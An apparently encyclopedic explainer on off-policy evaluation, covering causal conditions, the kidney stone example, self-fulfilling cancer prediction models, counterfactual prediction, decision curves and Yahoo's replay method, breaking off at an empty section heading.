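# Off-policy evaluation: judging new decision rules, including medical AI, from past data

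## Decision rules, logged data and the value of a policy

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions that people or machines made under a different rule. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their delayed consequences, where "policy" means a decision rule. Trying out an untested rule in medicine, education or online recommendation can be expensive, risky or unethical (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022, *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*), so people have to judge it from existing data first.

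A study of kidney stones is small enough to work through by hand. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, followed 350 patients who had open surgery and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small incision in the skin. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the results by stone size:

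| Stones | Open surgery, successes | Keyhole surgery, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large (2 cm or more, or several stones) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

### Policies, rewards and values

A policy is a rule that assigns each patient either a treatment or a probability of receiving each treatment. Examples include "keyhole surgery for everybody", "keyhole surgery for small stones, open surgery for large ones", and choosing between the two operations by tossing a coin.

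The behaviour policy is the decision rule that produced the records. Nobody wrote it down in the London hospitals where these patients had their operations, but the counts show roughly what it was. Surgeons chose the keyhole operation for 76% of patients with small stones and 23% of patients with large ones. According to Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, doctors were trying to spare patients the complications of open surgery unless the stones were very large. The target policy is the new rule whose value the analyst wants to estimate.

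The reward is the number that scores an outcome, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Somebody has to choose it, and a reward that also included cost or complications could rank the same policies differently. Charig's team, for example, put the total cost of open surgery at £3,500 and of the keyhole operation at £1,861.

The value of a policy is the average reward that would result if everyone were treated by it. To write this down exactly, statisticians assign each patient one potential outcome for every available action: Y(open) is what would happen to this patient after open surgery, and Y(keyhole) what would happen after the keyhole operation. Let X stand for what the doctor knows about the patient beforehand, and π(a | X) for the probability that policy π gives action a to such a patient. In the form that Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy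 Evaluation*, use, the value is

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · Y(a) ]

where the sum runs over the actions and E is the average over the population of patients. Take somebody with a large stone whom open surgery would cure and the keyhole operation would not, so that Y(open) = 1 and Y(keyhole) = 0. A policy that sends such patients to keyhole surgery three times in ten earns 0.7 from this patient, and "keyhole surgery for everybody" earns nothing. V(π) is the average of these contributions.

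A policy's value therefore describes a population. In *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021) distinguish the question of whether new patients will do better under another treatment from whether one particular past patient would have done better. Standard off-policy evaluation addresses only the first question. Answering the second requires further assumptions about the chance events in that patient's case.

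### What the log leaves out

Each of the 700 patients had one of the two operations, so the log contains one potential outcome per patient, and the other never happened. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025, *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*). Whenever the target policy would have chosen a different operation from the surgeon, the outcome that the formula requires is missing.

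It can be misleading to judge a new policy by the average outcome of the patients whom doctors happened to treat as the policy would have. This method gives a success rate of 82.6% for "keyhole surgery for everybody" and 78.0% for "open surgery for everybody", even though open surgery has the higher success rate for both small and large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because 77% of the keyhole patients had small stones, which are easier to treat, compared with only 25% of the open-surgery patients.

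A policy of giving every patient the same operation would apply to the full mix of patients, 51% with small stones and 49% with large. Applying each operation's success rates to that mix gives 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3% for open surgery and 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9% for keyhole surgery, which reverses the order of the raw success rates. The surgeons' own practice achieved 80.3%. The gap of 5.4 percentage points between the two policies has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so even with the right adjustment, data from 700 patients leave real doubt about which is better.

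The shortcut is sometimes accurate. For the rule "keyhole surgery for small stones, open surgery for large ones", it gives 79.9%, against 80.0% from the adjusted calculation. The results are close because surgeons' choices matched this rule about equally often in both groups, for 76% of small stones and 77% of large ones. The error appears when agreement with the rule is correlated with how ill the patient is, and the simple average alone cannot show whether it is.

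In intensive care, the treatment patients receive is strongly linked to how sick they are. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examines records of patients with sepsis, an infection that leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. One estimate in the paper ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others, but the only patients whose care matched that policy were those who had received neither, and they were at low risk from the start. The paper also plots mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but this was weak evidence for the policy, because the plots for a policy that chose doses at random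 and one that never treated anybody had the same U shape. For vasopressors, the plots did not distinguish the three policies.

### Three conditions for recovering the value

The calculation by stone size turns 700 one-sided records into an estimate of V(π). It is right only if three things hold.

The recorded outcome must be the outcome of the recorded action, a condition that statisticians call consistency. Hospital records easily violate it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a recorded "action" may be the order for a drug and not its delivery. If the patient never got the dose, the outcome of going without the drug is recorded as the outcome of taking it. "Open surgery" in the kidney stone data covers several procedures, so Y(open) has no single meaning if some of them work better than others. The outcome of an action also has no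 single meaning when other people's treatment affects the patient. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, mention vaccination against an infectious disease, where one person's risk depends on who else has had the vaccine.

There must also be no unmeasured confounding, meaning no unrecorded influence on both the treatment and the outcome. Stone size was a confounder, but it was recorded, so the analyst could compare patients with stones of similar size. Bottou gives the example of whether an experienced surgeon was available, which the records do not include. This could have influenced the choice of operation and certainly could have affected its result. If the experienced surgeons did more of the open operations, part of that 83.3% is due to their skill, and a hospital without them would not achieve it.

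This condition is the hardest to defend, because no test on the data can establish it. Gutman and colleagues stress that hidden confounding causes a bias that does not shrink as more patients are added. Analysts can use a sensitivity analysis to check whether the recommendation would hold under an assumed amount of hidden confounding. Randomisation removes the problem, because when chance picks the treatment, with probabilities that depend only on recorded variables, nothing unrecorded can have influenced the choice. Knowing how often doctors chose each treatment is no substitute, a point Rawat (2026) makes about logging probabilities in general in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The 76% and 23% above come from exact counts, but they do not show why a given patient got one operation and not the other.

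An evaluator cannot adjust for a measured confounder if the released data omit it. Lee and colleagues prove that when a data release merges patients whose differences matter for the policy being evaluated, the policy's value can become impossible to determine, however many records are added. Without the stone-size column, the kidney study would favour keyhole surgery even if it had seven million patients instead of 700.

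The last condition is overlap, which means that any action the target policy may take must have had some chance of being taken in similar cases in the data. The smallest group in the kidney table is the 80 patients with large stones who had keyhole surgery, which is enough to estimate the value of either policy of giving everyone the same surgery. Suppose surgeons had never used keyhole surgery on large stones. We could not then estimate the value of "keyhole surgery for everybody" from the data, but we could still estimate the value of "keyhole surgery for small stones, open surgery for large ones", because that policy never uses the missing combination. Some textbooks use a stronger condition, that every patient could have received every treatment.

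Gottesman and colleagues found a failure of overlap in their sepsis data. Doctors treated nearly all of the sickest patients aggressively, and many of those patients died. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. That makes little clinical sense, but the data could not correct the mistake because they contained poor outcomes with treatment and almost no outcomes without it. Very rare actions also cause problems, because the estimate then depends on a handful of patients.

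### From one decision to many

The choice between two operations is a single decision, but treatment often involves a series of decisions, each based on the results of the last. Suppose the surgeon sees the kidney stone patient again after three months and must decide whether to operate a second time, and later perhaps a third. The state is the information about the patient when a decision is made: the size of the remaining stones, the condition of the kidney and the operations so far. A trajectory is one patient's sequence of states, actions and rewards over time. The policy must give an action for every state the patient might reach. An operation today changes the state at the next visit, so the analyst cannot score the decisions as if they were unrelated and add up the results.

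Rewards along a trajectory are usually subject to discounting. The analyst picks a number γ, at most 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γᵗ, so that later rewards count for less. The value of the policy is the expected total:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ ], with actions chosen by π

Gottesman and colleagues divided each sepsis patient's stay into four-hour steps and gave a single reward at the end, +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. The average stay was 13 steps, so a survivor with an average stay earns 0.95¹³ × 100, or about 51. Mortality among their patients was 21%, so the doctors' own policy has a value of roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or about 30. This value depends on length of stay as well as survival, so it should not be read as a survival rate. A policy that saved no more patients but sent survivors home sooner would have a higher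 value.

A decision may depend on the patient's whole history, meaning every measurement and treatment so far. Because histories are unwieldy, most work in reinforcement learning replaces them with a compact state and assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what comes next. Small changes in how the state is built can greatly change the learned policy. In one test, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state and learned a treatment policy. They repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original one in just 26% of cases. The state can also omit a variable that guided the doctors, in which case the analyst's choice of state reintroduces confounding. Zhao therefore warns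 against treating the assumption of a Markov decision process as proof that confounding has been eliminated.

For sequences of decisions, the three conditions must hold at every step. In Wang and Tom's version, each treatment choice must be independent of the potential outcomes given the patient's recorded history up to that point, and each available treatment must have some chance of being given after every history that can arise. The potential outcomes include intermediate outcomes, such as the state of the kidney at the second visit, because later decisions depend on them. Schulte and colleagues (2012) show in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that, under these conditions, the distributions of the potential outcomes can be derived from the distributions in the observed data.

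### Ways of estimating, and other names for them

Estimators fall into three families. Some reweight the records, so that a patient counts for more if the target policy would have chosen that patient's treatment more often than the doctors did. Others predict the outcome of each action in each state and average the predictions over the actions the target policy would take. The kidney stone calculation did this, using four success rates as its model. Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods, using weighted records to correct the outcome model's errors. With enough data, they are accurate if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. Reweighting has no systematic error when the behaviour policy's probabilities are known, but it can be very unstable if the two policies differ a lot. Outcome models are more stable but can have systematic errors. All three families need the conditions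 above, so close agreement between several estimators on the same records is a useful check on the arithmetic but can't rule out a confounder missing from those records.

Statisticians have long studied the same problem using different terms. They call reweighting "inverse probability weighting", and the behaviour policy's probability of treatment the "propensity score". Overlap is "positivity" or "common support", and the absence of unmeasured confounding is "ignorability" or "exchangeability". A policy for a series of treatments is a "dynamic treatment regime", which has one rule per decision point for choosing a treatment based on the patient's history so far. The average treatment effect, the quantity most familiar from clinical trials, is the difference in value between a policy that gives everybody the treatment and one that gives everybody the alternative. The estimate for open against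 keyhole surgery was 5.4 percentage points. Statisticians generally begin from potential outcomes and state their conditions explicitly, whereas reinforcement learning researchers tend to begin from a Markov decision process. Uehara and colleagues observe that each community is often unaware of the other's results, although methods from either can usually be used in both.

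## A cancer survival model that is accurate and still does harm

Many hospital decision rules begin as an outcome prediction model, a statistical model that estimates what will happen to a patient from characteristics such as age or tumour size. Clinicians then add a cut-off, such as "give chemotherapy only if the predicted risk of recurrence is high". In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) argue that introducing such a model means introducing a new treatment policy. They say the model's worth depends on what happens to patients under that policy, and that this can't be determined from its accuracy under the old one.

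Their main example is advanced lung cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so an accurate model based on growth rate predicts shorter survival for them. A clinician might therefore withhold palliative radiotherapy, which can ease an incurable cancer or slow it down, believing that these patients won't live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinician would be withholding it from the patients who gain most from it.

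### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. Suppose that in the past every patient had radiotherapy.

| Tumour | Share of patients | One-year survival with radiotherapy | One-year survival without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | half | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Slow-growing | half | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A model fitted to the hospital's records predicts survival of 0.5 for fast tumours and 0.8 for slow ones, which is exactly right. The hospital then starts withholding radiotherapy whenever predicted survival is below 0.6. With a reward of 1 for each patient alive after a year, the old policy has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 and the new one 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50, so 15 more of every 100 patients die within the year.

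Researchers usually check a prediction model's discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the model's ability to separate patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration as the agreement between predicted and observed outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients with a predicted survival of 0.8 should survive.

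In a group of 200 patients, 100 with each kind of tumour, 130 survive under the old policy (80 slow, 50 fast) and 70 die (20 slow, 50 fast). There are 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The model ranks 80 × 50 = 4,000 of them correctly, and 4,100 are ties between patients with the same kind of tumour. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or about 0.66. Under the new policy 100 survive (80 slow, 20 fast) and 100 die (20 slow, 80 fast). The model now ranks 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs correctly and ties on 3,200, so the AUC is 0.80. The model scores better under the new policy because more patients with fast tumours die.

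### When discrimination survives the harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model used with a given cut-off is both self-fulfilling and harmful. By their definitions, it is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful to a group of patients if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one.

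The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. The new rule treats only one of the two groups, so only one group's treatment changes. If the rule treats the patients with good predicted survival, and the treatment never lowers survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall. The rule does harm exactly when it withdraws treatment from a group that the treatment helps or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on the historical data, so a high AUC in earlier validation studies does not rule out harm.

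Within this setting, the change in AUC does reveal whether the rule did harm, but only to somebody who also knows what doctors did before:

| New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
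| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The first row of the table shows the invented hospital, and the last row shows its example in reverse. Suppose nobody had radiotherapy in the past, so the model predicts survival of 0.2 for high-risk patients and 0.8 for the rest. The hospital then starts giving radiotherapy to the high-risk patients. Average survival rises from 0.50 to 0.65, but the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.66. A monitoring team that looked only at the AUC would withdraw a rule that was saving 15 lives in every 100 patients.

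Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for a range of treatment effects, keeping only settings where the treatment was beneficial on average. They found harmful self-fulfilling prophecies even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the two groups, and in some of these cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They left other settings to future work, including continuous predictors and hospitals where treatment already varied from patient to patient. They offer the table as a way to find out afterwards whether a model did harm, and advise against relying on it for new models.

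The result matters for regulation because the American and European medicines agencies plan to monitor medical AI after approval mostly by its predictive performance.

### What calibration can and cannot reveal

In the invented hospital, calibration reveals the harm better than the AUC does. The model still predicts a survival rate of 0.5 for patients with fast tumours, but the actual rate is now only 0.2. Comparing the two rates would show that something had changed, and if nothing else about the patients or their care was different, the lower-than-predicted survival would point to harm.

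People usually respond to poor calibration by updating the model, but here that would hide the damage. A model refitted to the new records predicts 0.2 for fast tumours. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.80, but these patients still don't get radiotherapy under the cut-off of 0.6.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose a model is calibrated on the historical data, and a rule based on it treats some patients and not others. The model stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment did not change or it makes no difference to the outcome. In the example, patients with fast tumours who had radiotherapy had a survival of 0.5. That figure can remain correct without radiotherapy only if radiotherapy does not affect their survival. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless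 for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is too strong when treatment has drawbacks. Suppose the hospital had withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 0.65 and the AUC at 0.66, and both predictions would have remained exactly right. Half the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for their survival. This is the best rule available in the example. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so continued calibration shows that the rule has not changed survival, but it does not show whether the rule has spared anyone a useless treatment.

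### Testing the policy instead of the model

The most direct test is a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of clinicians to have access to the model or not. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups' patients is the effect of introducing the model. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker because other policies may have changed at the same time. The result of a cluster trial also reflects how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If the invented hospital's doctors followed the rule for only half of the fast tumours, average survival would fall to 0.575 instead of 0.50.

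An ordinary randomised trial of the treatment can also provide the data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest averaging the outcomes of the patients whose random assignment agreed with the policy. In a hypothetical trial of radiotherapy with 200 fast and 200 slow tumours, a coin toss gave half of each group the treatment. The hospital's rule agrees with the assignment of the 100 patients with fast tumours who went without radiotherapy, of whom 20 survived, and the 100 patients with slow tumours who had it, of whom 80 survived. That gives 100 out of 200, or 0.50. For "radiotherapy for everybody" the same calculation gives 130 out of 200, or 0.65. The same shortcut went wrong with the kidney stones, but it is safe here because the coin toss made agreement with the rule unrelated to how ill the patient was. The calculation assumes that clinicians would follow the rule perfectly.

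Cluster trials are usually slow and expensive. When one is cheap, van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that it may be enough to build an ordinary prediction model and test it in the trial. Otherwise, they recommend models designed from the start to predict what each treatment would do, because the effects of using such a model are foreseeable.

### Three ways of mishandling past treatment

Most prediction models come from records in which some patients had already received the treatment being considered. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) describe the "causal blind spots" in three common ways of dealing with this. A patient and doctor want to know the patient's risk with the treatment and without it, and none of the three approaches reliably estimates either.

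One approach is to include the treatment as a predictor, so that users can compare the predicted risk with and without it. The PREDICT model, developed from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with blood pressure medication as one of the predictors. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes this medication and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, the model estimates a risk of 15%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers this to 11%. The estimate is higher with medication because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises cardiovascular risk and is missing from the model. The difference is therefore no reason for her to stop taking it.

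This approach has other problems besides confounding. Selecting patients can create a false association, as in studies restricted to people with heart disease, where obesity seems to protect against death. People of normal weight in such a study are more likely to have developed heart disease for some other, more dangerous reason. A model may also adjust for a consequence of the exposure. An analysis of British health records found that smoking was associated with a lower risk of dying from COVID-19. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the analysis adjusted for respiratory diseases that smoking causes.

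Another approach is to use only the records of patients who had the treatment, or only those of patients who didn't. If the PREDICT team had left out everybody on blood pressure medication, their model would still have given this woman a risk of about 11%, because it would describe people healthier than her. The practice is common. In a review of 58 prognostic studies of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, every study included only patients who were already on the machine, yet the main stated purpose of 11 of them was to help decide whom to put on it.

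The remaining approach is to ignore treatment, so that the model predicts risk under whatever care was usual at the time. One such model, for patients in hospital with pneumonia, was meant to identify those who could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home based on that prediction would have deprived them of the care that kept their risk low.

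Some of these problems don't affect the invented cancer model. Because every patient had radiotherapy, 0.5 and 0.8 are valid predictions of survival with radiotherapy. But the doctors have no predictions of survival without radiotherapy to compare them with.

Van Geloven and colleagues accept that one of the two numbers can sometimes be enough, for example when the risk without treatment is already low, or when the outlook is poor even with treatment. The second case needs care, because the invented hospital went wrong this way. A treatment cannot raise survival by more than the survival rate of those who receive it. If only 1% survive with radiotherapy, it can save at most one patient in 100, and its side effects may well outweigh that benefit. If 50% survive with it, the benefit could be as much as 50 percentage points.

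### Predicting what each treatment would do

Prediction under intervention means estimating what the outcome would be if a patient did or did not receive a particular treatment. The target is E[Yᵃ | X*], where Yᵃ is the potential outcome under treatment a and X* are the predictors available when the model is used. For the invented patients with fast tumours, the predictions are 0.5 with radiotherapy and 0.2 without, and the difference of 0.3 is a reason to treat.

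Estimating these quantities from ordinary records requires the same three conditions as estimating the value of a policy. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025) make the task more practical by separating the variables that developers need to remove confounding, X, from those that clinicians need to use the model, X*, which can be a few measurements they have to hand. Developers can fit the model by predicting outcomes from X among patients who received treatment a, then averaging those predictions over patients who share the same X*. They can also fit a model on X* directly, weighting each patient who received a by the inverse of the probability of receiving it.

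Checking the accuracy of such a model is harder than usual, because nobody observes Yᵃ for patients who had a different treatment. The aim is to estimate the average squared error if everyone had received a:

ψ(a) = E[ (Yᵃ − μ̂(X*))² ]

where μ̂(X*) is the model's prediction. The same two strategies work here. The weighting estimator takes the squared errors of patients who received a, divides each by e(X), the probability of receiving a given X, and averages over the whole test set, with zero for everyone else. The conditional loss estimator uses a second model, h(X), to predict the squared error that each patient would have had under a. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

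ψ̂(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ h(Xᵢ) + (1{Aᵢ = a} / e(Xᵢ)) · ( (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ*))² − h(Xᵢ) ) ]

The indicator 1{Aᵢ = a} equals 1 if patient i received a and 0 otherwise. As with other doubly robust estimators, only one of e and h has to be right. The prediction model itself may be wrong, since the formula measures its error. Boyer and colleagues derive similar weighting and modelling estimators for the AUC.

In the first simulation, about half the patients started a treatment, and the models were meant to predict outcomes without it. One model ignored treatment and the other used weights to correct for it. A standard test on the observed outcomes favoured the model that ignored treatment, with an error of 2.9 against 5.5. Without treatment, that model's true error was 3.6 and the weighted model's was 1.0. The weighting estimator recovered both true errors. In a second simulation, the true AUC was 0.784.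 The standard calculation gave 0.742, and the weighting estimator gave 0.762 when its model of treatment was wrong. The doubly robust estimator stayed within 0.002 of the truth when either one of its two models was wrong.

The results on real data were less clear. Boyer and colleagues used an American study of heart disease to predict ten-year cardiovascular risk in people who never start statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Of the 4,149 eligible people, 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease. On the observed outcomes, the ordinary model had a slightly smaller error (0.069) than the one tailored to life without statins (0.072). The doubly robust estimates reversed the order, with errors of 0.090 for the ordinary model and 0.087 for the tailored one. The doubly robust AUCs were 0.740 and 0.751, respectively. The ordinary model generally underestimated the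 risk without statins. But the three estimators' results differed more than they should have. Their AUCs for the tailored model were 0.727, 0.751 and 0.778, which suggests that at least one of the supporting models was wrong.

None of these methods would have worked for the invented hospital, because its records contain no patient who went without radiotherapy. That makes e(X) for "no radiotherapy" zero and the weights undefined. The hospital would need a trial, or records from a hospital with a different practice. If doctors there had left one in ten patients with fast tumours untreated, for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival, each untreated patient would count ten times and the estimate would show the survival of 0.2.

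### The case for checking accuracy

Validation checklists exist because many models fail at a more basic level. A review of 308 prediction models in psychiatry, which Efthimiou and colleagues cite, found most of them at high risk of bias. Some models fit the quirks of a small dataset and fail on new patients, and others depend on measurements that clinics don't make. The review *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* describes PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias. It has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation, including ones on data leakage and fairness. These checks are worth making even for someone who cares only about a policy's value, because there is little reason to adopt a policy built on unreliable predictions.

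The invented model would still pass the most relevant checklists. It has a clear population, predictor, outcome and time horizon, and its predictions would hold up in any similar hospital that gave everyone radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make this objection to the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist, which allows developers to leave treatment out of the model. Meeting that checklist makes predictions dependable as long as treatment does not change, but the model is meant to change treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues would keep the checklists but require developers to state which treatment decision a model is meant to inform and under what treatment its predictions hold.

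Decision curve analysis is a stronger answer, because it scores the decisions that follow from a model. Its measure is net benefit:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold, the predicted risk above which the clinician intervenes. TP counts the patients above the threshold who have the outcome, and FP counts those who do not. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, derive the formula from the benefit B of intervening for a patient who has the outcome and the harm C of intervening for one who does not. At the threshold, a rational clinician is indifferent between intervening and not, so p × B = (1 − p) × C, and p / (1 − p) can replace C/B. British guidelines recommend statins at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%, which implies that helping one patient who would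 have had a heart attack or stroke justifies treating nine who would not. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with intervening for everybody and for nobody.

The method works well for a decision such as whether to take a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer, the main example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019). Whether a man has cancer today does not depend on whether he has the biopsy, so the prediction cannot be self-fulfilling. For treatments, the guide accounts for the effect when setting the risk threshold. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, the benefit and harm balance at a risk of 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, they balance at 5%. This reasoning is sound when the relative effect is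 about the same for everyone, as may be nearly true of statins, because the patients at highest risk then gain most.

The invented cancer rule does not fit this pattern. Vickers and colleagues mention a similar case, palliative surgery, in which the "intervention" for high-risk patients is supportive care without the operation. At the invented hospital, the outcome is death within a year, the intervention is withholding radiotherapy, and the threshold is a 40% risk of death. Of every 100 patients, the rule selects the 50 with fast tumours, and in the historical data 25 of them died and 25 survived. The net benefit is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.083. Giving everyone radiotherapy scores 0, and withholding it from everyone scores −0.083. The rule therefore scores best on the decision curve, even though it causes 15 extra deaths per 100 patients. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all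 and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the general reason for the positive score, which is that net benefit is above zero whenever the observed event rate among the selected patients exceeds the threshold. Here the event rate is 50% and the threshold is 40%.

The error comes from assuming, as Kerr and colleagues openly do, that B is the same for every patient with the outcome and C is the same for every patient without it, whatever their predicted risk. No single C fits both slow and fast tumours here, because withholding radiotherapy causes no deaths among patients with slow tumours but kills 15 of the 25 patients with fast tumours who would have survived with radiotherapy.

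The rule's net benefit is negative at any threshold above 50%, so the method would have rejected the rule if the hospital had set the threshold there. But to know to do that, a doctor would need to know how well fast tumours respond to radiotherapy, and the historical data lack that treatment effect. Kerr and colleagues warn that a decision curve cannot be used to choose the threshold, and they recommend separate curves for groups with different benefits or costs. Vickers and colleagues point to a version of the method for models that predict the benefit of treatment. In the invented hospital, such a model would predict a benefit of 0.3 for fast tumours and none for slow ones, so only patients with fast tumours would get radiotherapy.

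Prediction also has uses that are not tied to one treatment. Efthimiou and colleagues mention counselling patients on what to expect, selecting people for further tests and informing personal decisions. The invented model is good for counselling. A patient with a fast tumour who is about to have radiotherapy has an even chance of being alive in a year, and may want to know that when planning the year. The prediction holds only while the treatment stays the same, and a model published for one purpose can end up being used for another. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery and was built only from patients who had the operation, but some people have suggested using it to help decide whether to operate.

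Predictions are also commonly used to identify people who need some kind of help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) examines how useful this is when several kinds of help are available. A student may be about to drop out of college for lack of money or for lack of mathematics, and midterm grades predict the dropout without distinguishing the causes. In the paper's simplest model, success requires two things, and each is missing independently with some probability. If that probability is a quarter, a success is worth 1, and supplying either thing costs 0.3, then even knowing exactly who will fail is worth only about 0.06 per person. A test for whether the second thing is the only one missing is worth about 0.13, though it predicts failure less well.

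## News recommendation at Yahoo and importance weighting for single decisions

The records contain only some of the reasons for the kidney surgeons' choices. Yahoo avoided this problem on its front page by choosing news articles at random for some visitors and logging the results. The conditions for recovering a policy's value therefore hold almost by design, so the Yahoo log illustrates well how the estimators work and what their drawbacks are.

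The Today Module was the most prominent panel on the page. Human editors kept a pool of about 20 articles and refreshed it every hour. The panel displayed four articles and highlighted one with a large picture. The policy chose which article to highlight for each visitor. For visitors in the "random bucket", the system drew the highlighted article from the pool, with equal probability for each article. The log recorded the visitor's characteristics, the highlighted article and whether the visitor clicked it.

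Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. The system observes a context x (the visitor), takes one action a (showing an article) and receives one reward r, here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is its click-through rate, the share of visits that lead to a click.

The random draw rules out unmeasured confounding. Every article had about one chance in 20 of being shown to each visitor, so any policy that picks from the pool has overlap. The evaluator also knows the behaviour policy's probabilities exactly. However, randomisation does not make the visits independent. The same person may come back several times, and is probably less likely to click on an article after ignoring it twice.

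### Replaying the log

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, evaluated policies on this log with a method they call replay. The evaluator goes through the log one visit at a time and works out which article the new policy would have highlighted. It keeps the visit, and counts any click, only if the visitor saw that article. The estimate is the number of clicks divided by the number of visits kept.

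With K articles in the pool, the chance of a match is 1/K, whoever the visitor is and whichever article the policy prefers, so the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits. The same averaging worked for the hypothetical radiotherapy trial, but replay also works for a policy that learns from clicks as it goes. The policy's history includes only the kept visits, so it grows as it would have on the live site. Li and colleagues prove that every possible history of T visits has the same probability under replay as in live use.

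The method needs a lot of data. Collecting T usable visits takes KT logged visits on average, where K is the number of articles, so 40 million logged visits and 20 articles yield about 2 million usable visits. That is still plenty for evaluating a fixed policy. Yahoo kept its real click-through rates secret, but if the rate were 4%, the standard error would be about 0.014 percentage points.

Replay estimates can be less stable for a policy that learns. Li and colleagues give the example of a policy that uses a random feature of the first visitor to choose either a perfect article or a useless one, then shows that article for ever. The policy's value is 0.5, but each run of replay gives 0 or 1, however long the log. Estimates for ordinary learning algorithms are much more stable. The team ran three of them 100 times each on random halves of a log of more than 4 million visits, and the estimates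 had standard deviations of between 1% and 2.5% of their means.

### How replay compared with live results

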